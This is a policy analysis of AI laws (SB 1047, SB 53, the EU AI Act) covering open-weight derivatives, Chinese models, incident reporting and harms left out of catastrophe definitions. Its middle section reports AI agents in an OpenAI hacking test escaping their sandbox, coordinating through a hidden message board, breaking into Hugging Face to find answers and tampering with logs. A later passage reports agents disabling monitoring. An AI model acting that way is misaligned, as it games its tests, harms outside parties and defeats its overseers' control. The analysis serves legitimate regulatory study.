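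SB 1047 directly required developers to account for the removal of a model's safeguards when assessing its risks. SB 53's requirement is less clear. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from letting others modify a model, and cheap removal of safeguards is certainly foreseeable. But large developers design their own assessments, so one that tested its model only with the safeguards in place could probably still comply. The European Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible for the result because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how large modifications will change the risk. That implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards.

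Two of the "nothing" entries depend on how a court would read the texts:

- SB 1047's list of derivatives includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the firm's $7,000 version isn't on it. The supporters' summary treats any modified version as a derivative, which is probably what the drafters meant. The original developer would still have had to test for such modifications, and it could have been responsible if its own model had materially enabled the harm.
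- The Commission's basic test is a significant change, and removing the safeguards could change the systemic risk a great deal with almost no computation. The AI Office could argue that this makes the firm a provider. The firm could point to the European Commission's own FAQ, which describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances and specifically above one third.

It is also unclear whether the original developer would have to report it in California if the modified version helped someone to kill people. SB 53 requires reports of incidents "pertaining to" a developer's own frontier models. These include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but a modification that the licence allows is hard to describe as unauthorised.

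### Ten modifications in a row

If ten firms each add 10^22 operations to the same model, one after another, the total is only 10^23 and the answers don't change. Larger modifications are harder to classify. If each firm instead used 2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the original compute, together they would put as much computation into the model as its developer did.

| | Ten different firms | One firm makes all ten |
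|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Original developer stays responsible, if each change counts separately | Firm becomes a developer at the second change (4 × 10^25), but only if the changes add up |
| **SB 53** | No firm reaches 10^26, so none has duties | Firm becomes a frontier developer at the sixth change (1.2 × 10^26) |
| **EU AI Act** | No firm reaches 6.7 × 10^25, so none becomes a provider | Firm becomes a provider at the fourth change (8 × 10^25), but only if the changes add up |

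SB 53 is clearest on repeated changes by a single firm, because it counts "any subsequent fine-tuning" by the developer. The Commission's guidelines have no rule for successive modifications. If a firm made ten equal changes and the AI Office compared the computation used for each with the total for the version just before it, the share would fall from 10 per cent for the first change to about 5 per cent for the tenth, and the firm would never become a provider. However, the guidelines' annex generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests that a firm couldn't avoid the duties by splitting one training run into ten.

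If ten firms modify a model in turn and it ends up with twice its original training, neither the EU nor California makes any of them the responsible developer. Under SB 1047, if each change counts separately, the original developer answers for a tenth version that it could hardly have foreseen. If the changes are added together, the second one takes the copy past the limit for a derivative, although neither firm has done enough to count as its developer.

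If the ten firms couldn't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the EU's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply instead. Each firm would pass it and become a provider with systemic-risk duties.

### What a developer can still do after release

Assessment works equally well for open and closed models because it happens before release. Under SB 53, publishing the weights counts as deployment, so the developer's report is due by then. The tests are much more informative if evaluators first remove the safeguards, as any user will be able to do. Evaluators should also try retraining the model with little compute, which is how researchers found that Evo 2's data filter was weak.

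Most later precautions depend on control of the weights:

- **Monitoring.** The developer can't see what people ask a copy on their own machines. It may learn of an attack from the news, so a duty to report incidents it has discovered will produce few reports.
- **Repairs.** The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.
- **Shutdown.** SB 1047's shutdown duty stopped at the copies the developer controlled, so publishing the weights did not in itself break the bill.
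- **Withdrawal.** The Commission can order a provider to recall a model. The provider could then take the file off a public site and law-abiding companies might stop using it, but copies on private computers would still work.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace harm to a model or its derivatives. This is difficult with open weights because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, a company can download, adapt and rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

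Developers don't have to publish weights on the day they launch a model. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. During those eleven days, Moonshot could in principle have watched how people used the model and cancelled the upload. A law could require a longer interval, which would give outside testers a chance to find faults while the developer could still act on them.

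A company can also let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, where it can inspect the training data and delete any fine-tuned model that is dangerous. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification.

### Foreign developers of open weights

Many of the open models that American companies use come from China. Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, both Republican chairs of House committees, published a joint report on 20 November 2026 after an investigation that began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

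IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it has deployed, and it estimates that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

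By March 2026, people had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. No developer or regulator could test them all.

As written, both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act can apply to foreign developers. SB 53's definitions don't limit the law to companies in California or the United States. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public site for download counts as placing it on the market. Foreign providers must normally appoint a representative in the EU, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the models have systemic risk.

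Collecting a penalty is harder. Alibaba has a reason to cooperate because it sells other things in Europe, but a start-up with no office, customers or bank account there could ignore an EU fine. California would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the company, and its maximum penalty is much smaller than the EU's. Some capable Chinese models may also be too small for SB 53 to cover, partly because distillation lets developers build capable models with less compute.

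The Commission's guidelines partly solve the problem by shifting the duties to a company that EU regulators can reach. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. But that company didn't train the model, and it may know little about the training data or the original tests.

American measures so far have other aims. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts American exports to Zhipu, a Chinese developer, but anyone can still download Zhipu's weights. A White House framework for reviewing advanced models is voluntary and expressly doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A bill described in Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) could lead to sanctions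 on Chinese companies for improperly copying American models, however safe or dangerous the new models are.

The House report focuses on the companies that use the models. Its twelve recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). This list would help companies find a model that later proved dangerous, but the rules would do little about criminals who use the models. The committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

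The evidence on adoption is fairly strong because the companies supplied it themselves, though it covers only three firms in detail. The report's claims about Beijing's intentions are more contentious. Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

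### Should the original developer answer for derivatives?

Open-source developers object to this kind of responsibility. They think the person who removes a safeguard should be legally responsible, because that person made a deliberate choice. They also argue that the original developer can't supervise thousands of strangers, and, as Andrew Ng argued against SB 1047, that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't adapt to harmful purposes. Lawyers might therefore advise a cautious company to keep every large model closed. Researchers could then no longer study such models, small companies would have to rent them from a few large companies, and users couldn't run them on their own machines.

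A newer objection is that if American developers stop publishing weights, American companies can download foreign models, including Chinese ones, whose developers the law barely reaches. The House chairs want more American open models for a similar reason. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seem to have caught up with or overtaken models from other countries in capability and adoption.

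SB 1047's supporters replied that only the original developer can test the model before an irreversible release. By the time a stranger removes the safeguards, no one can stop the model from spreading. The developer also knows the model best and has the money to test it. The supporters' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* explains that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. Under the bill's reasonable-care standard, that developer would not have been automatically liable for whatever a modifier did later.

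This reply is persuasive for predictable changes that take little compute, such as removing safeguards. It is much weaker for a modification that uses a large share of the original compute, because the modifier has the resources to run its own tests and may have created abilities that the first developer never saw. The EU's approach of shifting the duties to the modifier at some point makes sense for such cases, but a criterion based on compute alone misses changes that use little compute and still matter a great deal.

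The reply also doesn't remove the burden on open development, because a developer whose model proves dangerous without its safeguards may have to keep the weights private. How much safety that adds depends on what attackers can already download. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. Keeping an American model with the same hacking skills private would now deny attackers little. The developer's decision still matters a great deal for an ability that no open model yet has, and a test before release is the last chance for anyone to act on the danger.

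## Did the catastrophe threshold work? The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Testing a model before release is itself risky. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, the models, without being told to, left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but the state's emergency office concluded that this event was not one.

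### What happened

The models were running as agents, meaning each copy worked through a task in many steps and could run software along the way. OpenAI kept each agent in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer without general internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability.

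OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to a training run in May. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed such activity in late May. But when the same service broke down in early July, the managers who handled the failure didn't know agents had been using it as a message board. They repaired it and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

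The test was extremely hard, and some agents searched other companies' systems for the answers. From 10 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Most of them already had the correct answers by then. In their written reasoning, they mentioned a further check on how they had found those answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

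Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. The same day, at OpenAI's request, the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

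### Where the accounts differ

The first reports disagreed about how many models took part. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives one in its headline, while OpenAI's statement that day described a combination that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three were involved. A week later OpenAI clarified that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

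The independent investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, where people had assumed one or two were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

Estimates of the attack's length range from a few hours to six days. Hugging Face first described more than 17,000 automated actions carried out within hours. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days, and the Washington Examiner says six. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* dates the first escape to 9 July, although OpenAI's timeline places an agent on the internet in May.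 Some of these figures probably cover only the main intrusion, while others include the preparations.

A more important disagreement is about who discovered OpenAI's part in the incident, because reporting deadlines usually run from discovery. OpenAI said in August that one of its own alerts started an investigation on 19 July, and that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The Attorney General's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

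The outside investigation can't settle what OpenAI knew in May, so the evidence on that comes mostly from the company itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in the same report that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer window, starting on 26 June, but that also leaves out May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

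### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authority, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
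3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The first kind doesn't apply because nobody was hurt and the agents took data and passwords, not a model's weights. The second comes closer, because an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are both on the law's list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The third fits the event best, but it also requires a death or injury.

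That leaves the fourth, whose conditions Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine one at a time in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. They conclude that it is uncertain whether the incident met them all, but that arguably it did not.

They were unsure about deception because, in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Greenblatt reports that the investigators have since found that agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating accepted. This makes deception easier to argue, although the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system and not necessarily the people monitoring them. The agents certainly got around a control, the sandbox, but exploiting a software flaw isn't always deceptive.

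KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack another company.

The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But this condition concerns risk, so the small amount of damage can't be decisive. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. That is a serious admission, but it is weak evidence about the chance of more than 50 deaths.

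On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators at a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow was clearly right about the first three kinds. His answer on the fourth was defensible but less certain, and he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published most of the relevant evidence.

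Outsiders also can't tell whether SB 53 covers the prototype. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and in its August account OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no compute figure.

A later disclosure may fit the fourth kind better. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deception and outside a test designed to provoke it, the only condition left to meet would be the one about catastrophic risk. A developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that it has nothing to report, the state may never learn of an incident it would have judged differently.

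### The same facts under the other rules

New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would not apply to an event outside that definition. The other texts define incidents differently.

| Text | What sets off a report | Deadline | Would it cover the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Death, injury or catastrophic damage, or deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, according to the state; arguable under the fourth kind |
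| **New York and Illinois laws** (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Same as SB 53 |
| **SB 1047** (vetoed) | An event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways | 72 hours | Probably |
| **FRONTIER Act** (pending) | Includes some events that have harmed nobody | 72 hours | Possibly; the lack of injuries would not rule it out |
| **EU AI Act and code** | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for a cybersecurity breach | OpenAI reported it; commentators disagree about whether it had to |

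SB 1047 could be triggered in four ways: autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm. The first and third describe what happened in July. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were "multiple" ways to trigger it.

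He is probably right, but the definition also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have made the same objection as under SB 53, that a break-in at one technology company is far removed from mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state would still have had an easier case, because it wouldn't have had to prove deception or argue about an exclusion for evaluations.

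The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI's announcement. Some of its triggers don't require harm, the requirement that excludes this incident from three of California's four kinds of reportable incident. OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July. If so, the Act's 72-hour deadline would have run out on 23 July, after OpenAI had made its public statement.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.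 The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

A single death is enough under the EU definition, whereas a catastrophe in California starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. But the EU definition still requires harm, and Hugging Face's losses may not have been serious enough. The code of practice is clearer because it requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

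OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's site, Hennis (2026) doubts that even this incident was reportable.

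One of the models in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more than a research prototype, so the AI Office can argue that the Act's duties for marketed models apply. If a similar break-in involved only a prototype that the developer never intended to sell, the developer could rely on the Act's research exemption to avoid those duties. It could also argue that the harm was too small.

One such dispute may already have begun. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on "RubyGems", an incident discovered later (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

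### Models that never leave the company

If OpenAI had released the prototype with its usual safeguards, the prototype would probably have caused less trouble. When OpenAI later reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its agents' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The version of that system in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

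Arnold and Llerena argue that this combination will be common. Developers use their most capable models before customers do, often with fewer safeguards, and the gap between internal and public models may widen as companies use AI for their own research. A law that applies only after release will miss much of this activity.

None of the laws and bills ignores internal use completely, but each has a limit that mattered in July:

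- The summaries that SB 53 requires cover only the risks from internal use that a large developer has assessed. A warning sign that OpenAI's own managers hadn't understood in June would not necessarily have appeared in one.
- Illinois and New York follow the same approach. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing what officials learn about internal use, because federal agencies are better placed to deal with threats to national security.
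- SB 1047's ban on internal use of unreasonably risky models had an exception for evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The duty of reasonable care would still have applied to how it secured the test.
- The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model extends to internal use, but the Commerce Secretary would first have had to learn of the danger.
- In the EU, the limit is the Act's exemption for research, which could also matter for Anthropic. One of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

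### Should developers have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting duty limited to disasters is almost useless, because governments will hear about mass deaths anyway. They also think SB 53 gets the order wrong for its fourth kind of incident. A developer must determine whether the incident involved deception or increased catastrophic risk before the duty to report arises, but it often can't tell until someone has investigated.

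They would instead require reports of events most likely to change what officials understand about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and security failures. Loss of control would have to be reported even if it hurt nobody.

Suppose California had already adopted this proposal and required a report within 15 days whenever a frontier model got onto the internet against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's team noticed such a case in late May, so the report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. A state official reading it might not have seen the danger. But somebody senior at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to file it, and in its own review the company blames weak escalation of early warnings.

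Opponents of a low threshold worry that it would produce too many reports. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five AI companies, refers to reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. These events differ widely in seriousness, and regulators could easily miss a report about a healthcare database among reports about paywalls.

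A state agency could plausibly read all 3,000 reports, but it could investigate only a small fraction of them. If a first reading took half a day, reading them all would take 1,500 working days, or roughly seven analysts for a year. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident took up to 18 person-days at OpenAI's offices, not counting the writing. At 18 days each, investigating all 3,000 would take about 245 analysts for a year.

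The solution depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals had different and sometimes conflicting goals and designs. An emergency service needs a few urgent reports it can act on immediately, while researchers looking for patterns can learn from hundreds of minor cases, even months later. Arnold and Llerena would therefore combine quick notice of the most severe incidents with periodic, possibly aggregated reports of the rest. A company still dealing with an incident could send a short notice first and the details afterwards.

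SB 53 requires companies to report little more than the date of an incident and a brief description. To understand the July incident, officials would also have needed to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier signs. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to study the causes, including by searching the training data for similar behaviour.

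The other objection is that mandatory reports discourage testing. A developer that runs demanding tests will find more misbehaviour than one that runs easy ones, and so will have more to report. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception makes sense for this reason. If a tester provokes a model into lying and it lies inside the sandbox, the test has worked. The exclusion is harder to justify once the behaviour affects an outside company, since the harm is then real whatever the tester intended. A law could keep the exclusion for contained tests and remove it for behaviour that escapes the sandbox.

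Arnold and Llerena would address the incentive problem by requiring a minimum amount of testing, so that a company can't avoid filing reports by not looking for problems. Protecting companies that report honestly would also help. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A purely voluntary system gives companies less reason to report, because those that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

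On balance, a lower threshold for short, confidential reports seems justified, because California's current definition sets one very high threshold even for a report that takes a company almost no work to write. The state could still reserve urgent deadlines and long investigations for the few incidents that need them.

### What California did next

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the incident they publicly called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. Newsom's office responded to critics of his veto of SB 1047 by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, and a state agency published the resulting recommendations in November.

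Two of those recommendations apply directly to the July events. Independent testing from training through deployment would cover prototypes that a company never intends to release. A state power to order an emergency shutdown could stop a test that had gone wrong, but only if officials knew about it. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI says it understood what its agents were doing. A shutdown power therefore needs a reporting rule that applies before anyone is hurt.

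Attorney General Rob Bonta acted without waiting for new legislation. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. He also says the company responded to his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

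OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. Other developers might conclude that disclosing problems exposes them to lawsuits, since this one draws on problems that OpenAI disclosed itself. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little.

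The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Counting each of 80 losses of control as one violation would bring the total to only $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count violations differently. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more.

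SB 53 may still apply to OpenAI's conduct, even though the state sued under older laws. Its rules on following a published framework and on false statements apply whether or not a reportable incident occurs. The complaint makes similar allegations, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public. But to prove a violation of SB 53, the state would have to show that the broken policies were part of the published framework, or that the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge whether the precautions were good enough, a broader question that SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer.

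## Harms missing from the catastrophe lists

The Hugging Face break-in was too small to meet most of SB 53's definitions. Other harms fall outside the law regardless of size because they don't involve any of the three kinds of conduct it lists, though some involve conduct very similar to those kinds.

### Gaps inside the listed domains

SB 53's cyber entry leaves out attacks that people meaningfully supervise. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack by a state-linked group that had used its Claude model. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how the group split the attack into tasks that looked innocent and gave them to Claude without the full context. AI agents did the work, but people planned it and assigned the tasks, which a court could well regard as meaningful supervision. In that case, SB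 53 might not cover a similar attack even if it destroyed $2 billion worth of property.

SB 1047 had fewer gaps of this kind. The text in AGORA covered precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure, and it also covered aiding and abetting other crimes if the model acted with limited human oversight.

Accidents are hard to fit into SB 53 as well. Suppose a company lets a model run a chemical plant, and the model misjudges a pressure reading and causes an explosion that kills 200 workers. The model hasn't helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and a mistake isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft, the crimes the law lists. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the explosion, because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. SB 53 also omits help with a large conventional bomb, since its weapons entry covers only CBRN weapons.

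The single-incident requirement and the three exclusions in AGORA's text of SB 53 narrow the definition further:

- Suppose agents shut down 30 hospitals over a month, and two patients at each are seriously injured. The total is 60, but SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a developer could argue that these were 30 small ones.
- The exclusion for public information covers a published recipe for a nerve agent, but probably not a working plan that a model has put together from fragments in forty papers, because no public source contains the plan.
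- If a gang attacks a company with ransomware it bought elsewhere and uses a model only to translate the ransom note, the model hasn't contributed materially to the harm.
- If the US military lawfully used a model in an operation that destroyed a $2 billion power station abroad, the exemption for lawful federal activity would apply. It doesn't extend to state governments or foreign armies.

### One large event and many small ones

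The single-incident requirement has its largest effect on harms that reach people one at a time. Assume that all the events below are of a listed kind:

| What happens | People seriously injured | Over SB 53's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| One event injures 51 people | 51 | Yes |
| 200 separate events injure 50 people each | 10,000 | No |
| 10,000 separate events injure one person each | 10,000 | No |

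The last two rows involve about 196 times as many injured people as the first. The threshold for property damage works the same way. If autonomous agents defraud two million people of $600 each, the victims lose $1.2 billion in total, but the fraud passes the $1 billion threshold only if a court treats it as one incident.

There is a reasonable case for regulating only catastrophes. When injuries happen one by one, somebody can notice the pattern after the first hundred and make the developer fix the product, but nobody can stop a large explosion halfway through. The worst catastrophes would also harm far more than 51 people. A 1 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, ten times the 10,000 injuries in the table.

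But the defence depends on somebody counting the injuries. If 10,000 injuries are spread over several thousand hospitals, each hospital sees only a few and may never connect them to a model. The minimum separates large events from small ones when the hazard is a weapon, but it excludes all the harm a product does to its users in private conversations, because no single conversation will injure 51 people.

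The EU code has no such minimum. Under the appendix in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories should consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach, as many cumulative harms do. Outside these frontier rules, people who suffer small injuries can sue for negligence or under product liability law, but each has to prove that the model caused the injury.

### Harms that other laws cover in part

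The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. These omissions leave a gap in the law as a whole only if other legislation doesn't address the same harms, and legislators have done a lot about some of them.

SB 53's list of catastrophic risks does not include psychological harm, such as a chatbot deepening a user's depression. The EU code requires a full assessment of such harm only if the signatory judges the risk systemic.

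California regulates companion chatbots through a separate law, SB 243, which it enacted in October 2025. The law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial, have protocols against suicide-related content and give minors extra protection, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). From July 2027 operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A California Assembly committee analysis quotes the law's definition, which covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. There are several exemptions, but the definition doesn't mention training compute, so a companion built on a very small model can qualify.

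Injured users can sue under SB 243, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* suggests this could lead to large damage claims. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed child-protection bills in September that include limits on chatbot sessions. New York also has a companion-chatbot law, and Colorado is writing rules for one it passed this year. Much of this legislation concerns children, so adults who come to depend on a chatbot have less protection.

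The EU code may not cover **discrimination** in hiring, since weaker models can show the same bias. Laws on how businesses use AI are better suited to this problem.

Colorado passed the best-known American law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement of the original in April 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower version on 14 May. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), the original required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the replacement mainly requires notice.

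The new duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) start on 1 January 2027. An employer that rejects a job applicant must describe in plain language, within 30 days, what part the technology played. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a person to review the decision. The act creates no new right to sue, but it sets out how developers and employers share the blame when somebody sues under existing discrimination law. Until 2030, the state must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court.

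Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the Colorado law's start, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the late-November date. California's rules on automated decisions, which are based on its privacy act, take effect the same day.

Colorado and California can treat the same hiring tool differently. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten. Colorado's rules cover the software if the ranking has more than a trivial influence on the outcome, while California's cover it only if it substantially replaces human judgement. The tool falls outside California's rules if the recruiter understands the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it. California also exempts many small businesses, but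 Colorado's rules apply to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

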